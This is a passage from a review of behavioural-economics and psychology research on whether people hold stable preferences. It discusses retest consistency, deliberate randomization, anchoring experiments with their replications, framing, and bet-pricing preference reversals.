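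Researchers have long disputed whether the effects of prompts show that people lack stable opinions. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, list research on prompts and low correlations between answers over time among the grounds for doubting that voters hold stable opinions. They also record the reply that many prompts work by giving people information, so a changed answer may be reasonable.

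Eye-tracking gives the sampling model some support. Jenke and King recorded where people looked on the screen and found that those whose gaze paths differed more between the two occasions were more likely to switch answers. People who read different attributes, or read them in a different order, may well have had different considerations in mind.

### Varying an answer on purpose

Economists have a third explanation, deliberate randomization, in which people give different answers because they want to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested it by telling people in advance that a question would be repeated. Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles chose between lotteries in ten pairs. Each lottery paid one of four amounts, in tokens worth five cents each, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In six pairs one lottery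 was clearly better, such as 85 tokens for certain against a lottery paying 12, 14, 16 or 96. The other four pairs were hard. In one of them, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

Students first saw each pair of lotteries three times, scattered among the other pairs and without warning that it would repeat. Later they saw seven of the pairs, including all four hard ones, three times in a row, and the instructions told them about the repetition. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so a student who picked each lottery in a pair at least once had a chance of being paid for either one, but not both.

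When the repeats were scattered, 90 per cent of the students varied their answer to at least one pair. When the repeats were announced, 71 per cent still did, almost always on the hard pairs. In the scattered part, each pair was also shown a further time with the option of paying one token to have the computer flip a coin, and 29 per cent of students did so at least once. In a final questionnaire, 79 per cent of those who had varied their answers to the announced repeats said they had done it deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification.

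Agranov and Ortoleva explain the wish to hedge with a model of a person who is unsure how cautious to be. She judges each lottery by whichever of her attitudes to risk is least favorable to it. The safer lottery rates poorly under her bolder attitude and the riskier one under her more cautious attitude, but a random mixture of the two may be acceptable under both. If she prefers the mixture, choosing differently each time is the only free way to get it. Her varying answers then reflect a definite preference and contain no error, even if they agree no more often than coin tosses would.

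Sixty-one per cent of the students varied their answers in both parts in ways that, Agranov and Ortoleva argue, only deliberate randomization explains. Their argument assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, and that people gather no more information, between one announced repeat and the next. They acknowledge that their data do not rule out random shifts in taste each time. The sampling model implies something like that, since new considerations could come to mind within seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva also reject the idea that students were discovering their preferences during the experiment, because switching should then have faded, and 71 per cent were still switching near the end. This is evidence against preferences that people construct once and keep, but not against preferences they construct anew each time.

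The students' stated reasons are useful evidence, but asking people why they chose different options prompts them to supply a reason. The coin flips that students paid for are harder to dismiss as an afterthought, although most students never bought one. In smaller follow-up experiments, half of the participants varied their answer to one of the hard pairs when the stakes were ten times higher. Answers also varied for 34 per cent of people choosing between payments at different dates and 42 per cent of people deciding how to divide money among participants.

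Adamo and Coricelli used the same design in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* and found that 84 per cent of people varied their answers when the repeats were scattered, and 65 per cent when they were announced. They also recorded how far each person's mouse strayed from a straight path to the chosen lottery, which researchers treat as a sign of hesitation between the two options. When repeats were announced, the mouse strayed much less after the first choice, as if people had made a plan and were carrying it out. When repeats were scattered, it strayed about as much each time. In the scattered repeats, 24 per cent of people were also inconsistent on pairs where one lottery was better whatever their attitude to risk. Hedging cannot explain that, and error is the most likely cause. So the same person may vary her answers on purpose in one setting and by mistake in another.

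Deliberate randomization could also explain the result of one of Jenke and King's experiments. They told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for a vote in each of four contests. Forty-five per cent did not choose A every time. Jenke and King take this as evidence of built-in randomness, since the respondents knew that A was more likely to be the better choice. But people who spread their votes over the four contests may have been hedging, as the students were.

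### Close choices and clear ones

People contradict themselves more often when a choice is close. Both main accounts predict this, so it does not show that people have no preference in close cases. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 53 per cent retest agreement when the gap between two options is half a point, and 91 per cent when it is three points. If a person instead answers by recalling three considerations from a pool, the predicted agreement is 51 per cent when the pool is split 55 to 45, and 95 per cent when it is split 90 to 10. Deliberate randomization also predicts the pattern, because people have no reason to hedge when one option is plainly worse. Jenke and King found that people switched less when the options differed more, but the effect was far too small to explain most of the switching.

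One of the clear pairs in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiment offered 17 tokens for certain against an even chance of 17 or 18. The better lottery was worth only half a token more on average, and 6 per cent of students were inconsistent over the scattered repeats. In the hard pair described earlier, the average difference was more than seven tokens, and 39 per cent were inconsistent. If every comparison carried the same amount of random error, the smaller difference should have produced more switching. The sampling model explains the result easily, since there is no reason to prefer the certain 17. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) likewise found that people switched more when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes, conflicted, and that the difficulty of the task could not explain the switching.

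This supports construction, but not decisively. A defender of the noise account can say that errors cancel when two options have outcomes in common. A student who misjudges what 17 tokens are worth to her misjudges both lotteries by a similar amount, so she can still tell which is better. Thurstone's model allows errors to be correlated in this way. The comparison does rule out the simplest version of the noise account, in which the gap in value alone determines how often people switch.

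### Retests of willingness to pay

Economists who put money values on rivers or wetlands have often treated the stability of people's answers as a test of whether they had a value to report. Brouwer (2012), in *Constructed preference stability*, sets out the reasoning that preferences constructed during the survey should be unstable and therefore unreliable. Brouwer asked people whether they would pay a stated price for an environmental good, in some cases followed by a second price, and asked again in a retest. He also asked them how far they had constructed their preferences during the survey. This design is better than inferring construction from instability because it measures the two separately. But it relies on people knowing how they reached an answer, and the wine shoppers who denied that the music had influenced them suggest that people may not know.

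Consistent answers to a repeated question don't reliably show whether a preference existed before the question was asked. Suppose a woman has never thought about what a wetland is worth and comes up with a different figure between 20 and 60 euros each time. If she is asked twice whether she would pay 10 euros, she says yes both times. Her neighbor has a settled value of 30 euros but reports it with small errors, so he may well agree to pay 30 euros in spring and refuse in autumn. A researcher who relied on the retest would wrongly class her preference as real and his as constructed.

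*Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment* (2017) reports that, over two years, willingness to pay stayed stable when people named their own figure but differed significantly when researchers calculated it from choices between packages with different features and prices. This makes the inference from inconsistent answers to constructed preferences look even weaker. If stability were the mark of a prior preference, people would have had one when asked the first way but not when asked the second. A simpler explanation is that the two methods differ in how much error they introduce or in what they bring to mind.

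Retests can also overstate stability because people choose whether to come back. In *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, people who agreed to a retest had already given more consistent answers in the first survey, so those whose answers vary most are the most likely to be missing from the second. Consistency also varied with the complexity of the choice and with respondents' cognitive ability.

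## Anchoring experiments and coherent arbitrariness

A person who gives the same answer twice may have held that preference all along, or she may have picked her first answer more or less arbitrarily and kept to it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, report six experiments in which people seem to have done the second. An irrelevant cue swayed the first value a person put on something, and her later values were consistent with the first. Ariely and his colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

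### Prices from a social security number

Most of these experiments used an anchor as the cue. An anchor is a number that people consider before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, even though the number appeared to be random.

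Ariely and colleagues applied the method to prices. In the first meeting of a market research course, they showed 55 MBA students six products: a cordless keyboard, a trackball, an ordinary wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some answers led to real purchases. When a purchase depended on the stated maximum, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price if it was no higher than the maximum. The maximum therefore affected whether a student bought but not how much they paid, so nobody could gain by misstating it.

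Students whose digits fell in the bottom fifth would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, and those in the top fifth would pay $56. For the ordinary wine the figures were about $9 and $28, and for the rare wine about $12 and $38. Across the six products, the correlation between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Someone who saw only the prices would have concluded that the students were choosing sensibly and knew what they liked.

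To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suppose that a person has a range of acceptable prices for a product instead of a single figure. She buys if the price is below the range and refuses if it is above. If the price falls inside the range, her preferences don't determine her answer, but she has to give one anyway, and it becomes a precedent. Suppose that her digits are 25 and her range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine at $25, then to stay consistent she has to say yes to the rare one too, and name maximum prices above $25 for both, with a higher one for the rare wine. Her answers are now consistent, although she could as easily have refused the ordinary wine.

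Ariely and colleagues deliberately leave open how a participant first decides whether she would buy at the price given by the last two digits of her social security number, but how she decides affects whether anchoring occurs. If she is equally likely to say yes or no to any price between $5 and $30, and then names a maximum at random from the part of that range her answer leaves open, her maximum will average $13.75 when her digits are 10 and $21.25 when they are 25. If her chance of saying yes instead falls steadily from certainty at $5 to zero at $30, her maximum will average $17.50 whatever her digits are, because she says no more often at higher prices, which lowers the average. Having a range of acceptable prices and staying consistent with her first answer are therefore not enough to produce anchoring. Her first answer must also be less sensitive to the price than it would be if she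 were comparing the price with a figure of her own.

### Prices for an unpleasant noise

The students may have been unsure what the products would be like to own, or what they could resell them for. The next experiments used a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which people could sample in full and could not trade. In the second experiment, 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), heard 30 seconds of it. The experimenters asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another about 50 cents, and did not ask a third group this question. Everyone then named their willingness to accept, the least they would take to endure the noise, for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. They did this three times for each duration, and often heard the noise in between.

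The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40 and the group without an anchor for 44. All three groups raised their prices for longer noises by similar proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though everyone saw the same distribution of computer offers. The 50-cent group more often asked for more than the computer offered, so they earned $1.53, compared with $2.16 in the 10-cent group.

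A third experiment, with 90 students, used noises ten times longer and took the anchor from three digits of each student's social security number, so that 678 became $6.78. Students with digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average and the rest for $3.55. This experiment also shows most clearly how people extend a first answer. Half of the students priced the noises from shortest to longest, and the other half from longest to shortest. The two groups asked for similar amounts for their first noise, $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600 seconds, although one noise was six times as long as the other. Each group then adjusted from its first price, so those who began with the short noise asked for $7.15 for the long one, while those who began with the long noise asked for only $2.01 for the short one.

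Ariely and colleagues next tested whether competition in a market would correct arbitrary prices. Fifty-three students bid in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders in each round heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment was 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had first considered a dollar. Over the rounds, bids within each group converged on a price that depended on the experimenters' opening question, and the gap between the two kinds of group did not narrow. Agreement between people who have all met the same cue is therefore no better evidence of an earlier preference than one person's consistency.

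The fifth experiment tested whether an early anchor or a recent one has more influence. Forty-four students priced three different but similarly unpleasant noises, considering a price of 10, 50 or 90 cents before each one, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but those who started with 90 cents still asked for more than those who started with 10 (63 cents compared with 45), even though they had just considered 10. When asked whether they would listen to the first noise again, 55 per cent said yes for 10 cents and 73 per cent for 90 cents, a difference that could be chance. On the third noise, the figures were 41 and 82 per cent. The students' answers were therefore fairly insensitive to the price at first, as the mechanism requires, and became more sensitive once they had a precedent. With only about 22 students in each group, though,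 there could also have been a real difference of some size on the first noise.

The anchoring effect did not depend on money. In the last experiment, 59 people at Berkeley chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a bigger drink.

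The anchors did not influence every judgment, however. At the end of the third experiment, students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Their digits did not detectably affect where they ranked it. In the fifth experiment, the anchors did not detectably change how many people chose the noise over having a finger squeezed in a vise. People seem to have had a view of how unpleasant the noise was compared with other things, but no settled rate for converting that into cents. The people who judged deaths against a standard loss of money showed the same pattern.

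### Paying for poetry, or being paid

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, doubted that people even know whether they would enjoy an experience, let alone its rate of exchange. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who presents whitewashing a fence as such a privilege that his friends pay to take a turn.

In the first of three experiments, 146 Berkeley undergraduates learned that their professor, Ariely, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. The experimenters asked about half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the others whether they would attend if paid $2. In the first group, 3 per cent said they would pay, and in the second, 59 per cent said they would attend. Then everyone learned that the reading would be free. Of those who had considered paying, 35 per cent wanted to attend, compared with 8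 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

In the second experiment, 164 MIT students priced readings of different lengths. Students who had considered paying $10 for ten minutes of poetry were willing, on average, to pay for shorter readings, while those who had considered receiving $10 wanted to be paid. Both groups named larger sums for six minutes than for one.

A student might reasonably take the first question as a hint about the reading's quality, since people aren't usually paid to attend a good performance. The third experiment was designed to remove this hint. Eighty-one students heard a minute of the reading, then received an answer sheet showing both questions, one about paying to attend and the other about being paid. They answered one if the last digit of their social security number was odd and the other if it was even. The digit also set the dollar amount. Forty-nine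 per cent of those who considered paying were then willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who considered being paid.

This is impressive, but the cue swayed a large minority of students rather than most of them. On average, both groups wanted to be paid to attend the reading, $1.13 in one group and $4.46 in the other, and about half of the students who had been asked to consider paying would still have stayed away from a free reading. Ariely and colleagues say that they deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience and that some experiences are plainly good or bad. They also found that although the direction of payment had a strong effect, the size of the digit used as a numerical anchor had none once they accounted for whether it was odd or even.

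### Why consistent answers do not prove a prior preference

If the noise experiments are right, a retest can be misleading. In the second experiment, the two anchored groups' average prices were about 20 cents apart, so half of the people were in a group about 10 cents above the overall average and half in a group about 10 cents below. If everyone would have named the same price without the anchor, and each person's price for a given noise varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 10 cents around their group's average, then the variance between people and the variance within each person's answers are both 100. The correlation between two rounds is then 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, entirely because of a single question asked at the beginning. That correlation equals the top of the range Converse found for policy questions.

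A person's choices can also be transitive, so that if she chooses A over B and B over C she always chooses A over C, even if she had no preferences beforehand. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers all her earlier choices and accepts transitivity as a rule will never break it. Economists often require only this kind of consistency before they attribute preferences to a person.

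So high retest agreement doesn't show that a person had a preference before the first question, because she may be repeating or extending an arbitrary first answer. Showing whether that answer was arbitrary requires an experiment that changes it, as these anchoring experiments did.

Precedent can explain only some of the agreement between answers, because a person can follow a precedent only if she remembers it, or at least if it has left some trace. The *Tom Sawyer* paper predicts the most coherence when choices come close together in time, there is a numerical scale, and people can easily see how one choice bears on the next. People also respond more to a difference when they can see it. In an experiment the paper cites, Frederick and Fischhoff asked people to price small and large quantities of ordinary goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the two prices was two and a half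 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each.

Few of these conditions held in Jenke and King's surveys, where people apparently didn't notice the repeated question but still gave the same answer 77 per cent of the time. They are unlikely to have been consciously sticking to their first answer. Voters who gave the same answers in surveys two years apart are also unlikely to have been recalling what they told an interviewer, although a person can forget forming an opinion and still hold it.

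### Attempts to repeat the results

The argument requires only that coherent arbitrariness sometimes occurs, but how much it matters depends on how common and how large the effect is. Results from later experiments vary widely on both.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits. When 79 students named selling prices for six products, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 and was statistically significant only for a financial calculator. Students with numbers in the top fifth asked about three times as much for the calculator as those in the bottom fifth, but this effect disappeared in a later experiment with another 79 students.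 Among 78 students who named buying prices, those with the highest numbers offered less than those with the lowest for five of six products. When another 108 students priced simple lotteries, the largest correlation was 0.08. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is probably real but small.

*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reports a replication of the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 20. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations (Hedges' g), whereas Maniadis and colleagues estimated the original difference at about 0.94. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the replication ran from −0.19 to 0.71, so the result was compatible with no effect. The difference also depended on counting every price above 100 cents as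 101 cents, as the original experimenters had done. Without that step, the two averages were almost identical. A closer comparison is impossible because the data from the original noise experiment are lost.

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that this was no failure to replicate, since the interval also included a sizable effect. They noticed that nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and people round them. If an anchor doubled someone's price from 3 cents to 6, both might be reported as 5. The Bologna students also responded less to the length of the noise than the original participants had, and the effect of the anchor relative to the effect of length was similar in the two experiments. This is a fair defence of the original result, but it makes the Bologna experiment uninformative rather than a successful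 replication.

Maniadis and colleagues worried more generally that a surprising result from one laboratory is often a false positive. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and that an experiment gives a significant result 80 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false. Then only 64 per cent of significant results are genuine. One successful independent replication raises the figure to 97 per cent, which is why they emphasised replication. Simonsohn and colleagues replied that the original paper reported five anchoring experiments on prices with p-values below 0.02, four of them below 0.01, and that selective reporting would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

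The most thorough attempt to reconcile the shopping experiments supports the original finding at a smaller size. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, had 116 students take an anchor from either their social security number or a shuffled deck of a hundred numbered cards. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price students would pay by 19 cents, and the source of the number made no significant difference. In a second study, of 82 students, the results were similar whether the researchers introduced the exercise as a class activity or as an experiment. In a third, of 216 students, a different number for each product had as much effect as a single repeated number. Asking students to recall what they had paid for similar things did not significantly weaken the effect. A meta-analysis of their own results and three earlier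 shopping experiments on willingness to pay gave an average correlation of 0.27.

Yoon and colleagues found that anchors had more effect when they spanned the prices people might plausibly pay. People would price a box of chocolates about the same whether the anchor was $50 or $90, because both are far too high. Plausible prices for the Los Angeles products overlapped least with the anchors, but this explained only a small part of why the results there were weaker.

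Another possibility is that anchors work when people think they are informative. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a third of the participants thought that an anchor based on their social security number was informative. At the University of Amsterdam, 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter to generate an anchor price between zero and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the least they would take. Students with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wine cost €6 or €7.50 in shops, so the anchors covered the plausible prices well.

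The table compares average prices after high and low anchors in these experiments.

| Experiment | People | Source of the anchor | High-anchor average divided by low-anchor average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying six products, MIT | 55 | Social security digits | 1.71 |
| Enduring a noise, MIT | 132 | Experimenters' question | 1.50 |
| Enduring a noise, Bologna | 116 | Experimenters' question | 1.29 |
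| Buying products, three later American studies | 392 | Social security digits or cards | 1.30 |
| Selling products, Los Angeles | 158 | Computer's random number | 1.00 |
| Buying products, Los Angeles | 78 | Computer's random number | 0.99 |
| Selling lotteries, Los Angeles | 108 | Computer's random number | 0.96 |
| Selling wine, Amsterdam | 316 | Rolls of a die | 1.05 |

The Amsterdam researchers concluded that anchors influence valuations only when people mistake them for relevant information. The results with numbered cards count against this, because students who drew a card at random were swayed as much as those who used their digits. The Amsterdam researchers reply that the instructions never ruled out a link between the cards and the prices. That is plausible for the third American study, in which each product had its own deck with numbers chosen to suit it, but less so for the first,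 in which a student used one card for a keyboard, a box of chocolates and a dinner.

Broader reviews don't settle the matter. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, gathered 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept. They describe early effects as strong and consistent, and later ones as weaker and less consistent. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effects on judgments of every kind. The average difference between responses to high and low anchors was large, at 0.83 standard deviations, and remained large after corrections for unpublished results. But the effects varied greatly, and there was evidence that they were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive to answer well. Both conditions applied in the original shopping experiment, so the large average gives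 little support to the claim that arbitrary numbers shift what people will actually pay.

### What an anchor does to a value

Even a large and reliable anchoring effect would not show that people had no value beforehand. The Mississippi is about 2,320 miles long. In an experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe, people who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, while those who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The river had a definite length, which these people didn't know. Similarly, someone whose price for a keyboard is influenced by her social security number might have a value for it that she knows only roughly.

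*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2022) distinguishes the pull of an anchor from the uncertainty of the judgment. People judge large quantities less precisely than small ones, so a wider range of answers seems plausible to them. In 11 experiments, 3,552 adults priced things such as hotels and donuts or estimated the number of dots in a picture, and anchors had larger effects on larger quantities. Comparisons of relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that uncertainty amplified an anchor's pull but did not produce an anchoring effect by itself.

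The failed replications don't establish that people's values are firm. If random numbers don't work as anchors, they will leave prices unchanged however vague those values are. The Amsterdam result is good evidence that a die roll does not affect the price students put on wine, so it removes one demonstration of arbitrary values. But it is poor evidence that the students had a definite price in mind.

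People may treat anchors as information, so that someone asked about 50 cents infers that the experimenters think this is roughly fair. Ariely and colleagues use their fifth experiment to argue against this explanation, because a person who was only gathering information should give the same answer after seeing the same three numbers in either order. Their argument rules out an ideal learner, but not someone who took the first number as a hint, named a price to match and then kept to it. She would be responding sensibly to the hint, much as McKenzie and colleagues suggest for other effects of context. But she had just heard the noise and could not resell it, so a hint about fair payment would hardly move her if she already knew the least she would accept. On this reading, she arrived with a range of acceptable prices, and the hint helped her choose one within it.

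An anchor may also work by changing what comes to mind. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people considered whether the average German car cost more or less than a given price. They recognized words such as "Mercedes" faster after a high price and words such as "Golf" faster after a low one. A student asked about a $70 keyboard may similarly think of reasons why it could be worth $70. This fits the sampling model of construction, with the anchor influencing which considerations the person recalls. The main rival explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach the edge of the range they find plausible. This explanation also assumes that people have such a range, but it doesn't assume that they think of reasons.

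The remaining possibility is that the anchor changes the price people report but not how they value the experience. The gap in prices lasted through nine rounds of noise, which is evidence against a passing distortion, although people who asked for high prices heard the noise less often and so had less chance to reconsider. The students' rankings of annoyances support this possibility, because the digits that changed their prices had no detectable effect on how bad they thought the noise was. Both results would make sense if people had a fairly stable dislike of the noise but made up the price. If so, a rater's score out of ten may be more arbitrary than a judgment that one output is better than another. However, the comparisons that anchoring left unchanged were mostly easy, such as a rare wine against an ordinary one, and the initial question in the poetry experiments affected whether people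 would pay to listen or wanted to be paid, not just the amount.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that measurements of an individual's susceptibility to anchoring are not dependable. Experimenters can still compare groups that received different anchors, but they cannot safely infer from how much an anchor moves one person's answer whether she had a firm value in mind before the question.

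## Framing and preference-reversal experiments

An anchoring experiment adds a number to a question, whereas a framing experiment only changes the words that describe the options. Psychologists call a resulting change in people's answers a framing effect. Such an effect is stronger evidence against a fixed preference than a rater's change of mind between Monday and Thursday, because random error does not depend on the wording. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer option A and everyone misreports one time in five. Then 56 per cent will choose A under either description. Many people will answer the two descriptions differently, but as many will switch from A to B as from B to A. If the percentage changes with the wording, the error must include a bias.

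### The disease problem

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the sure program. A second group read the same story, but 400 people would die under their sure program, and their gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the sure program. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people see lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and that they avoid risks when they stand to gain but take them when they stand to lose.

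Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if each person had a definite answer to each version, the totals imply that at most 22 per cent would have chosen the sure program both times and at most 28 per cent would have gambled both times. At least half would therefore have changed their choice with the wording.

The effect has held up much better than some of the anchoring results. In 2014, dozens of research teams in the Many Labs project repeated well-known experiments and gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The wording shifted choices in the same direction as in the original experiment, by a little over half as much.

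### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Changing the kind of answer people are asked to give can matter as much as changing the wording of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce preference reversals. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The $ bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

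In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the P bet about half the time, but when they did, they later priced the $ bet higher in 83 per cent of cases. The opposite reversal was rare. The second experiment used buying prices, which tend to be lower, and the third used real money and a roulette wheel. The table gives both kinds of reversal as a share of all pairs of answers.

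| Experiment | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Slovic describes how the pattern also appeared on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87 per cent of the people who chose the P bet in one pair asked a higher price for the $ bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the pattern, but it persisted when they tested for 13 possible flaws, including weak incentives and the presence of psychologists. Later experimenters eliminated it in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

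### Why the method changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing an attractive bet start with the amount they could win and reduce it, usually by too little, to allow for the chance of losing, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no correlation with which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly influenced choices but not prices.

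Slovic and his colleagues later generalized the idea as compatibility: a feature of an option counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. Dollar prizes should therefore matter more when the answer is a dollar price. When the experimenters replaced money prizes with things like a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The pattern also appeared without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of people chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one. Compatibility is probably not the whole explanation, since some reversals remained with non-money prizes, and Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, ruled it out as the only significant cause.

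A second mechanism, prominence, affects choices. People tend to choose the option that is better on the most important feature, perhaps because that choice is easy to justify. In one study, participants chose between two road safety programs. The first would hold casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the second would hold them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. Two thirds chose the first. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Someone who wrote $30 million as the cost of the first program, for example, evidently thought $55 million was too much. Judged this way, only 4 per cent preferred the first program.

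The psychologist Christopher Hsee found a third mechanism by varying whether people saw options together or separately. In 1996 he asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Students who saw only one offered $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. Hsee argued that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

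In a 1998 experiment by Hsee, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a large, underfilled cup. People who saw both servings offered more for the larger one. It's hard to believe that anyone prefers less ice cream, so the separate prices look more like poor estimates than a different preference.

### How random error can imitate a reversal

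A lopsided pattern of reversals doesn't by itself refute the noise account. Suppose a person truly prefers the P bet, but random errors lead her to choose the wrong bet 10 per cent of the time and to price the wrong bet higher 30 per cent of the time. She will choose P and price $ higher in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, of her pairs of answers. She will choose $ and price P higher in 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent. The usual reversal is then almost four times as common as the other, even though her preference is fixed, because she makes more errors when pricing than when choosing. Schmidt and Hey, who put the same questions to people on several occasions to estimate their errors, concluded that pricing errors accounted for a considerable fraction of reversals and choice errors for few.

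Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered this possibility. In their model, a share p of true preferences favors the P bet, people choose wrongly at a rate r, and they price wrongly at a rate s. The usual reversals then outnumber the others by (2p − 1)(s − r), which in the example is 20 percentage points. But the model could not reproduce their results. Error rates below one half can move an observed share towards 50 per cent but not past it. The students in the first experiment priced the P bet higher only 11.6 per cent of the time, so no more than 11.6 per cent of their true preferences could have favored it. They chose it 51 per cent of the time, so their choices would have to have been random. Random choices would have been unrelated to the prices, but students chose the P bet in 73 per cent of the pairs where they priced it higher and in 48 per cent of the others. They also rated their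 preferences as fairly strong on average, and no weaker when they reversed them.

A more flexible noise model does fit all four proportions in the first experiment. It fits if 15 per cent of true preferences favor the P bet and people err in 11 per cent of choices and half of pricings in those cases, but in 44 per cent of choices and 5 per cent of pricings in the other 85 per cent. However, these error rates imply that people who prefer the $ bet choose almost at random, which researchers can test by repeating the choices.

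In the main experiment of *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked 184 people to choose eight times between an 80 per cent chance of £12 and a 25 per cent chance of £50. The participants also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sure sums, which showed roughly what sum they found as good as the bet. Finally, they valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider. The instructions avoided mentioning buying or selling. Loomes and Pogrebna took the median of each person's four valuations of each bet so that random errors would largely cancel.

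When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from repeated choices, 13 people had a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. With the slider valuations, 118 people did, 117 of them in the usual direction. Of those 117, 102 had chosen the £12 bet all eight times. Someone who preferred the £50 bet but chose wrongly 44 per cent of the time would choose the £12 bet in all eight choices about once in 700 attempts. Of those 102 people, 85 valued the £50 bet at more than £12, the most the other bet could pay.

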